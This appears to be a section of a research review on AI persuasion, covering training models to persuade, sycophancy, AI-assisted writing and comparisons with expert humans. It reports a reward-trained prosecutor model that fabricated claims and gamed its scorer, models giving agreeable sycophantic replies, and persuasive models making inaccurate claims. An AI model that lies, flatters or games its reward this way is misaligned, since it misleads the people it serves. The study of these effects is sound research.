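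A system can also adapt to a reader without being given a description of them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly adapted to physiological signals from 24 participants. On average, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 with sensing on and 2.33 with it off. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that people discount a tactic once they notice it, but the experiment was small and measured how persuasive the chatbot seemed to participants, not whether it changed their opinions.

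### Training a model to persuade

Fine-tuning on persuasive texts changes the model itself, whereas instructions and descriptions do not. Dalmiere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and measured changes in people's opinions after each. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it was still refusing requests to write persuasively. They then trained it on claims paired with arguments for them. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two texts, in this case the argument that had persuaded people more in an earlier experiment.

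The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. They gave GPT-4 each reader's background and values and prompted it to tailor the text to them. A comparison group read neutral texts.

| Texts | Average change of opinion, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Personalised, by GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Personalised, by the model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
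| Personalised, after adding persuasive examples | 0.178 |
| Personalised, after adding preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive examples clearly helped, with an effect of 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage. Preference optimisation added almost nothing, perhaps because it reused the same collection of arguments and the model may already have learned most of what it could from them. Personalised GPT-4 texts did no better than neutral ones, unlike in some experiments covered in a later section. The trained model was told to make a text more persuasive, but its training examples paired bare claims with full arguments, so it learned to add reasons as well as change the wording. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

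Reinforcement learning can train a model to persuade without examples of good persuasion. The model writes messages, receives a reward when they work, and gradually produces more of the kind that were rewarded. Testing thousands of messages on people would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually use another model to simulate the reader.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small Llama model in this way. Over three rounds of messages, it moved a simulated Llama reader by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale before training and by 0.38 points afterwards. It also became more persuasive to two models it hadn't trained against, so it had learned more than how to persuade one particular reader. But the choice of reader mattered far more than the training. The untrained model moved a Mistral reader by 1.34 points, over six times as far as the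 Llama reader. There was no human result to show which reader was more realistic.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports better results from more frequent feedback. After each turn, the simulated person replies, and the system separately probes how persuaded that person is. The model in training can then learn which turn helped, not just whether the whole conversation succeeded.

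Training on persuasion alone can also teach a model to lie. Wei and colleagues used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, with a small Qwen model as prosecutor and a larger one as juror. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10%, the untrained 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised it by 49 percentage points, and the trained one raised it by 86. Training also increased the number of made-up claims from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model also made up more claims when it played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles it had never trained in.

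Logical appeals were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were false evidence and misrepresentation. A reward based only on the result doesn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, so the model can learn whichever is easiest to find. The best balance came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonest or coercive tactics. This builds the formula's condition on the candidates into training.

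### Why ordinary chatbots sound agreeable

Developers usually train ordinary chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This is the same selection process as before, except that it happens during training and the raters are the audience. A finished chatbot may sound agreeable in its first draft because raters often preferred agreeable replies.

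*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) cites evidence from Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched their own views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a sycophantic reply over a correct one.

Dönmez and Falenska studied how language models sound when they argue with someone. They used posts about social and political issues from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. All the posts and comments dated from before 2016, so no language model had written any of them. The researchers gave 13,504 posts to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, adding only the sentence "You have one chance to change my view," which doesn't specify a tone.

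Software then checked the replies for nine kinds of social signal, such as knowledge, support, conflict and trust. Nearly all the models' replies contained markers of trust, often an opening such as "I understand your perspective". In the human comments that had earned a delta, trust was the second-rarest signal. A reply counted as containing a signal if a single sentence did, so a stock opening could account for much of the difference.

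To compare the other signals, the researchers used odds ratios. If *p* is the share of model replies with a signal and *q* is the share of successful human comments with it, the odds ratio is

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For support, meaning emotional or practical help, the ratio was about 6.5. If 10% of the human comments expressed support, that would put the models' share at about 42%. The ratios for similarity and knowledge were about 0.6 and 0.5, so the models expressed these less often than people did. Yet among people, these two signals were the most strongly associated with success. Comments that earned a delta had 1.84 times the odds of conveying knowledge, and 1.58 times the odds of expressing similarity, compared with comments that didn't.

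The researchers also showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a GPT-3.5 reply and a human comment that had earned a delta. Three people judged each pair, and in 83% of cases the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The crowdworkers also agreed with more of the model's replies than of the human comments (92 versus 66).

These raters were predicting someone else's reaction, so the experiment didn't measure any change of mind. The human comments they passed over had persuaded the original posters, while nobody knows how those posters would have responded to GPT-3.5. The experiment also can't show that the trust markers caused the result, because every GPT-3.5 reply in the sample had them. The models are also old. The study provides good evidence that models trained on human preferences produced agreeable openings without being asked to, but it didn't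 include versions from before that training, so it can't confirm that the training was the cause.

### Persuasive techniques in everyday conversations

Users often want information or advice rather than an argument. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 such conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They started with Reddit questions about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge, and had a model play users who reacted in 15 different ways. In some conversations the chatbot only had to give the next response, while in others it was told to be persuasive and convince the user that its answer was correct.

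Another model then labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each reply, from a list of 40. Of the 7,657 replies generated without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Some figures in the table are calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

| Technique | Models, no instruction to persuade | Models told to persuade | People on Reddit |
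|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Reflective thinking (prompting users to reason for themselves) | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

The list of techniques is so broad that a step-by-step explanation of how nicotine patches work counts as a logical appeal, so the first column doesn't mean that chatbots are constantly trying to change people's minds. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a technique's presence doesn't make a message persuasive. The labels were also rough. When checked against two human experts, the labelling model had a precision of 58.3%, so roughly four in ten of its labels matched neither expert's.

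Comparing the first two columns is more informative because the same method produced both. When told to persuade, models reframed matters more often and almost stopped prompting users to think for themselves. That could leave users less able to weigh an answer, even if every statement in it is true. But the persuasive prompt also described the model as an expert in simplifying information, which may explain part of the change.

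The topic mattered more than the simulated user's behavior. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Qwen3 made more positive emotional appeals, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence.

### When a high score fails to persuade

All these methods use a measurable proxy for the result someone wants. Ratings are a convenient one, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they may overestimate persuasion, because people may call a message effective when that seems the proper answer or when they are only imagining the situation.

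Simulated readers aren't much better. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply separately. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 53.9%, while guessing would be right half the time. The task is hard, since the models knew the poster only from one post, and the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Still, a judge this inaccurate would be little help in choosing between 12 drafts.

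Some of the errors were systematic. People were more likely to change their minds after replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording was linked to slightly more success with people but made no clear difference to the models. Words such as "we" and "our" weren't reliably linked to persuading people, yet the models were less likely to accept replies that used them. If the resident used one of these models to choose a letter, it might reject "we both want the market to be busy" because of the word "we", which wouldn't matter to a councillor.

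Asking several models might not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so averaging their answers could preserve a shared mistake.

Optimisation can make a weak proxy worse, because training favours whatever raises the score, including wording that exploits the proxy's errors. In the Old Bailey experiment, the juror was a model that had to report its belief as a number after each turn. The trained prosecutor began to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which fit that scoring procedure but would probably seem odd to a human juror.

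## What happens when people let AI word their own opinions

A resident who asks a chatbot to reword the toll letter still signs it, so councillors who find the letter pushy or friendly will think the same of the resident. Reading and approving the chatbot's sentences may also slightly change what the resident believes.

### How readers see the person behind the text

Röttger and colleagues ran five studies in which 2,939 British adults wrote about politics and nearly 20,000 others read the texts. In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three proposals from a pool of 100, on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then wrote another paragraph, working only from the rating, the reasons or the finished paragraph.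 The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own paragraph.

Writers edited the AI version 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it outright in 63% of cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. In about half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words.

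Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers left out AI versions that the writers liked less than their own, since people would be unlikely to send those. AI help changed readers' impressions on all 29 dimensions. The table shows some of the changes on 0 to 100 scales. Its last column is an inference from the research on resistance described earlier, because these readers reported only their impressions.

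| Impression | Change with AI help | Possible effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 | More reasons to agree, but also more claims to dispute |
| Clear | +9.5 | Fewer objections based on misunderstanding |
| Friendly | +4.5 | Less hostility towards the writer |
| Angry | −3.7 | Less hostility towards the writer |
| Confident | +7.8 | More resistance if the confidence seems dogmatic |
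| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 | More resistance from people who disagree |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 | Slightly more resistance, since the writer seems less receptive |

Default AI help therefore removes some things that make readers resist and adds others. It makes writers sound warmer, which fits the advice on receptiveness, but also surer of themselves, when the advice is to hedge. It also made writers seem better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers, which gives readers less reason to dismiss them as ignorant.

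People whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure gained the most apparent confidence from AI help, 18.3 points, while people who already seemed very sure gained 2.6. AI help also made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with what the writers had reported about themselves, so it didn't usefully correct for hesitant writers sounding less confident than they were.

Much of the change came from content the models added. The average shift across the 20 scales was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. It was 6.0 when the model had the full paragraph and was told to "improve" it, and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it. Asking a model to rewrite a finished letter is therefore safer than asking it to write one from notes, though rewriting still changes how the writer comes across.

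AI help doesn't always make opinions seem stronger. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The results may differ because the models in the British studies had a stated opinion to express, while people who rely heavily on a model may also let it decide how firmly to take a side. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar.

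### Why warnings and instructions did not help

The writers in the main British study disliked some of these changes in principle. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their writing clearer at 80.8 out of 100, and of AI making their political stance seem more extreme at 35.0.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers would behave differently if they knew about the changes. They showed a pop-up warning to some of a new group of 669 writers. One version said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and writers seem less open to changing their views. Those who saw a warning had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

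The researchers conclude that writers probably don't make their choices out of ignorance. This seems too strong, because writers can't learn from a general warning whether the paragraph in front of them has the problem. A resident might accept that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice that "I support the toll" has become "the toll is essential". A warning that marked the changed phrase might work better.

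Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't clearly help either. In a further study with 769 writers, models working from lists of reasons made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction that explained the problem and asked the model not to distort the writer's stance, the shift was 6.2 points, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

Reranking, which uses reward models to choose among several drafts, reduced the distortion to 3.4 points. One reward model predicted how extreme each draft would seem, and another used the writer's reasons to predict how extreme their own paragraph would seem. Suppose the models predict that readers would place the resident's own paragraph at 70 on a scale from 0 (against the toll) to 100 (for it), and two drafts at 74 and 65. The first draft is 4 points too extreme, and the second is 5 points too moderate. More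 writers objected to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate, so the system multiplied the first kind of error by 0.688 and the second kind by 0.448. The penalties are 2.75 and 2.24, so the system would choose the more moderate draft.

With reranking, which chose less extreme drafts, writers preferred the AI version outright in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without it. Reranking also removed about 27% of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, because readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear. Reducing this distortion may therefore make a company's product less popular, which gives the company little reason to do it.

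### Do the changed impressions matter?

In the fourth study, 802 readers played a game that measured how much they trusted the author of a paragraph. In each round they had 20p and could give some of it to the author, who would supposedly receive three times that amount and decide how much to return. Readers gave 1.56p more to authors of AI-assisted paragraphs. They gave 2.49p more where AI help had changed impressions of the writer the most, and 0.58p more where it had changed them the least.

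The 1.41-point persuasive advantage described earlier comes from the fifth study, which had 7,996 readers. The advantage was 2.87 points for the paragraphs that AI had changed the most. If the more confident tone caused any resistance, the rest of the text's appeal outweighed it, at least when people read a single paragraph by a stranger.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that distortion itself drives these effects, but their design can't establish this. AI help changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and the most-changed AI texts may have replaced the weakest paragraphs. The models also worked from lists of reasons, so they may have added arguments. Comparing reranked and ordinary AI versions of the same opinion would be a better test.

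Readers might also react differently if they knew AI had helped. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that messages with an AI label seem to reveal less about the sender's moral character.

### Complaints that get a better answer

People also use AI to word requests that someone has to grant or refuse. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 complaints that Americans submitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between March 2015 and March 2024. This government agency records how financial firms respond to each complaint. The researchers used detection software and counted a complaint as likely AI-written only if it scored at least 99%. The share of such complaints rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% by March 2024. (Some accounts give other figures because an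 earlier version of the research, *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2023), covered about 820,000 complaints.)

After ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of likely AI-written complaints won some form of relief, such as a refund or a correction, compared with 39.9% of likely human-written ones. This gap doesn't show that AI caused the better outcomes, because people chose whether to use it. AI users might have had stronger cases or complained about problems that firms fix more readily. Or they might have been people who usually struggle to get relief, in which case the gap would understate AI's effect.

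The type of complaint did matter. In the raw figures, AI-written complaints had 1.46 times the odds of success. Once the researchers allowed for the date and about 200 types of complaint, this fell to 1.22.

To account for hidden differences between users and non-users, Shin and colleagues needed factors that affect whether people use AI but not how a firm treats their complaint. They chose how many households in each person's zip code had internet access and how many residents there spoke a language other than English at home. They used these factors, along with other information, to predict who would use AI. They treated the difference between this prediction and what each person actually did as a measure of hidden characteristics, and included it when estimating AI's effect on relief.

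By this method, AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). People who used AI would apparently have been less likely than others to succeed without it. In 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, neither fact about the zip code predicted relief, which supports the assumption behind the method. But AI may also have led some people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, and their cases may have been different.

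Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect wouldn't separate the effect of wording from that of content. The researchers controlled for meaning with a numerical summary of each complaint, but the summary could miss a date or document that the AI prompted someone to add. They therefore ran three experiments in which people imagined handling complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Some complaints were originals, and ChatGPT had edited others to improve their presentation without altering the facts.

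| Participants | Purpose of the edits | Increase in likelihood of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 301 adults | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.31 |
| 303 graduates who had worked in finance | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.32 |
| 406 people who had worked in finance | Clarity, with length kept about the same | 0.17 |

These increases are large enough to matter. In a pilot study, complaints that had won money in real life scored 0.53 points higher than complaints that hadn't, so the 0.31-point gain is more than half that difference. The smaller result in the last experiment suggests that length may have helped the edited versions in the other two, although the last experiment also used different complaints. Offering imaginary money costs nothing, so a bank employee might be less generous.

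This is some of the best evidence that rewording can change a decision, though it concerns clarity more than gentleness. Another group, asked what they would want AI to improve in such complaints, put politeness well below clarity, coherence and professionalism. The boundary between wording and content is also unclear. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) includes a system for scoring how clearly a complaint alleges a specific error by the bank. Making a buried allegation obvious adds no facts, but it gives the person handling the complaint something new to act on.

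Shin and colleagues see AI as an equaliser for people who struggle to put their case. The same result implies that firms have been rejecting some valid complaints for being badly written. The researchers suggest that regulators check whether firms treat complaints with similar facts consistently, which would also help people who don't use AI.

### When suggestions change the writer's mind

Writing assistants often suggest how to continue a sentence as the user writes it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

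People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some participants probably followed the assistant because they were in a hurry, since those who finished quickly followed it more. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on about five sentences.

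The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Both effects are small, and they may not have lasted, since the survey took place in the same session.

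Few participants noticed the bias. 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. Knowledge of persuasion tactics offers little protection here, because people don't think of autocomplete as an attempt to persuade them.

Warning people about the bias may not protect them either. A later study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had more than 2,500 participants (Science News Explores, *Sneaky*), who wrote about issues such as standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Biased suggestions again shifted their attitudes. The researchers warned people before or after the task, but Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

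Both experiments used deliberately biased assistants. Jakesch and colleagues had to repeat their hidden instruction throughout the text, because GPT-3 otherwise began suggesting text that supported the other side when participants argued strongly for it. The results show what a company or government could do with a popular writing tool, but an ordinary assistant might have a much weaker effect or reinforce what its user already thinks.

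### Reacting instead of composing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a biased AI assistant, then interviewed each of them while replaying the session. They describe three stages in how suggestions influence writers. A suggestion first interrupts the writer's own thinking. The writer then decides whether to accept it, mostly by asking whether they agree with it. Finally, the writer adapts it by adding a personal example or changing a few words, but usually keeps its main idea.

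One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". This is a low standard for including something in a statement of one's own views. A resident writing about a toll who accepts every true sentence about struggling shops will end up with a letter about shops, even though many other true things can be said about the toll. Participants felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant offered.

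Even a rejected suggestion could influence what people wrote about. Two people who disagreed with a favourable assistant wrote rebuttals, so they spent their time on topics it had raised.

The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of mentioning it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed themselves. These figures need some caution because autocomplete responds to what someone has already written, so a person who begins a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

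This analysis reuses the earlier experiment's data, so it helps explain that experiment's results but doesn't independently confirm them. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people persuade themselves when they elaborate on a suggested idea, but acknowledge that their work doesn't strictly show cause and effect. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that people who argue back rehearse their own case, except that people using a writing assistant may be rehearsing a case the assistant supplied.

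They advise designers to save inline suggestions for moments when the writer's direction is already clear, and to put new ideas in a sidebar with several alternatives. The resident can do something similar by writing down the argument for the toll before opening the chatbot. This would protect the resident's choice of ideas, but the British writers had also written their own paragraphs first, and most still preferred the AI's version.

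### Who answers for the wording

Academic publishers hold the human author responsible. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) cites the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. Many publishers also require authors to disclose AI use. But a bare disclosure doesn't show whether a chatbot fixed the commas in the toll letter or changed "toll" to "contribution".

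There is good reason to hold senders responsible even for words they didn't choose. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes authorship as being able to defend a text, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. If a councillor objects to "contribution", the resident can explain or withdraw the word. If the resident could blame the chatbot instead, nobody would have to answer the objection.

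Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, found that people whose argumentative essays were mainly AI-generated were less willing than people who wrote alone to take responsibility if critics judged the essay deceptive or biased.

Approving a text also gives people only weak control over it. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), based on interviews with news professionals, argues that what matters is whether the people held responsible can recognise and influence the decisions that shaped a text. The resident can easily check the toll price in the letter, but will find it much harder to notice that the letter makes its author sound eight points more confident. The British experiments suggest that a warning wouldn't help.

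The resident should therefore answer to the councillors for what the letter says, while the developer should bear much of the responsibility for predictable distortions that users can't easily see. Developers can measure these distortions across thousands of texts and can reduce at least one of them by reranking. The developer's share grows if it has secretly made the assistant favour one side. Participants in the 2023 experiment could read every suggestion but not the hidden instructions, so they had no chance to approve the bias in the sentences they accepted.

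## How much wording changes minds compared with facts

A resident with one evening to improve the toll letter could soften its phrasing or look up more facts about buses and traffic. The political debate experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues is the closest test of whether softer phrasing would persuade anyone. Respectful counterarguments drew better replies, but people kept their positions.

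### Changing the tone but not the argument

GPT-4 wrote each counterargument in four parts, each from a separate prompt, and the researchers joined the parts into one message. They could therefore replace a sentence beginning "Oh brilliant!" with one containing "with respect" without changing the evidence that followed. The table shows how each feature affected the 3,303 people whose replies the researchers analysed.

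| Feature of the counterargument | Rise in high-quality replies (percentage points) | Openness to other views | Position on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect instead of ridicule | 9 | Rose | No clear change |
| Evidence instead of emotion | 6 | Rose | No clear change |
| Willingness to compromise | 5 | No clear change | No clear change |
| No mention of a party | 4 to 5 | No clear change | No clear change |

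The rise from 24% to 47% in high-quality replies is an estimate from a statistical model, and it roughly equals the sum of the four gains. Among the 151 people who received the best version of all four features, 47% wrote a high-quality reply, compared with 29% of the 148 who received the opposite combination. These groups are small, but the real gain may be nearer 18 points than 23.

The researchers measured openness by asking whether there are valid reasons to disagree on the issue, whether opponents are less intelligent, and whether opponents know what they are talking about. Someone could become more open in this sense and hold the same opinion just as firmly. Rudeness also made people think the argument was weaker and the opponent less well informed, even though the argument came from a separate prompt. Tone did not change what people concluded from the argument.

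People who read evidence ended up with much the same positions as people who read the emotional version, in which the opponent gave no argument and only expressed feelings such as anger or sadness. These results therefore don't show that facts persuade and tone doesn't. Every participant read some kind of opposing response, so the researchers couldn't tell whether all the versions changed people's positions equally or none did. The evidence was also only a sentence or two long.

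### Telling a model to supply facts

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gave people far more information and included a comparison group. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, which argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again.

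The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The plain one told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to:

- provide facts and evidence
- tell stories
- show that other people agree
- appeal to the participant's moral values
- draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate
- choose freely from all these strategies

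The instruction to provide information worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points relative to the comparison group, while the plain instruction moved them by 8.34. The next best instruction beat the plain one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

The result for moral reframing is compatible with Feinberg and Willer's experiments because the comparisons differ. They compared reframed texts with texts that appealed to other values or were unrelated to the issue. Here, reframing was compared with a model free to use any approach. A model also has less room for evidence when it has to build its case around someone's values or spend several turns asking questions.

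To see whether evidence explained the differences, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they called information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but this estimate was very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Across all the conditions the researchers randomised, information density explained 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

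### When a model picks its most persuasive reply

The same researchers also tried the selection method described earlier. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

This raised the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models by 2.32 points on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models averaged only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added 0.26 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

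The replies that the reward model chose for the Llama models contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough, because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not hold for replies written under the same instruction. Still, it suggests that the reward model had learned to select for something besides the number of claims, which may have been more relevant facts, a better order or better phrasing. The experiment can't separate these, but it is the most likely place in this project for wording to have had a sizeable effect.

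### Knowing the reader

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to each reader, which many people worry models will do, added 0.43 points to persuasion overall, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. They tried three methods: telling the model what the participant thought and why, training models on conversations that included personal details, and giving such details to the reward model. The details covered nine further matters, such as age, political party and trust in AI.

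Adapting to a reader may still be useful. The 0.43 points are only what the profile added, and even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to whatever the participant says during the conversation.

A single message can't adapt in this way, so tailoring might help it more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) included this comparison. (PsyPost's article, mentioned in the first section, describes the same research.) In two experiments, one on immigration and one on school teaching, about 3,700 Americans encountered GPT-4 in one of these forms, or joined a comparison group:

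- a general message
- a message tailored to their background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which the model asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

The tailored message did no better than the general one. The researchers could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a benefit as small as 0.43 points. They also note that other experiments have found significant benefits from tailoring.

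The conversations did no better than the messages either. In the *Levers* experiments, however, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message from it. The American conversations always lasted six turns and used an older model, which may explain part of the difference.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The "facts" that persuaded people in the British experiments were checkable claims, and some of them were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of claims scored above 50. The most persuasive models made less accurate claims when the researchers told them to supply information.

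| Model | Accurate claims with other instructions | Accurate claims with the information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Falsehood doesn't seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs short of true ones it can recall.

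The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instruction and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained about 22 claims each, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

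### Experts against a slowed-down model

If models persuade mainly by supplying more information, they should lose much of their advantage when they have to write as slowly and briefly as people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Models and people tried to persuade British participants about ten policies. The researchers told the models to supply information and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

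| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

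The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy positions that everyone argued for. During coaching, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness wasn't statistically significant.

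The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write messages of similar length at a similar speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Any skill the AI had in phrasing gave it no visible advantage over people writing about as much as it did.

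Slowing the AI also cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were inaccurate.

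The debaters' figures complicate this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The human experts may therefore have made each claim more persuasive by choosing it better, fitting it to what the other person had just said, or wording it better.

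The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may also have reduced resistance by leaving participants less opportunity to think of counterarguments. They expected opinions formed with less scrutiny to fade faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. Among the people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

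### Real money for charity

People can report a changed opinion on a survey without acting on it, so the same team also measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

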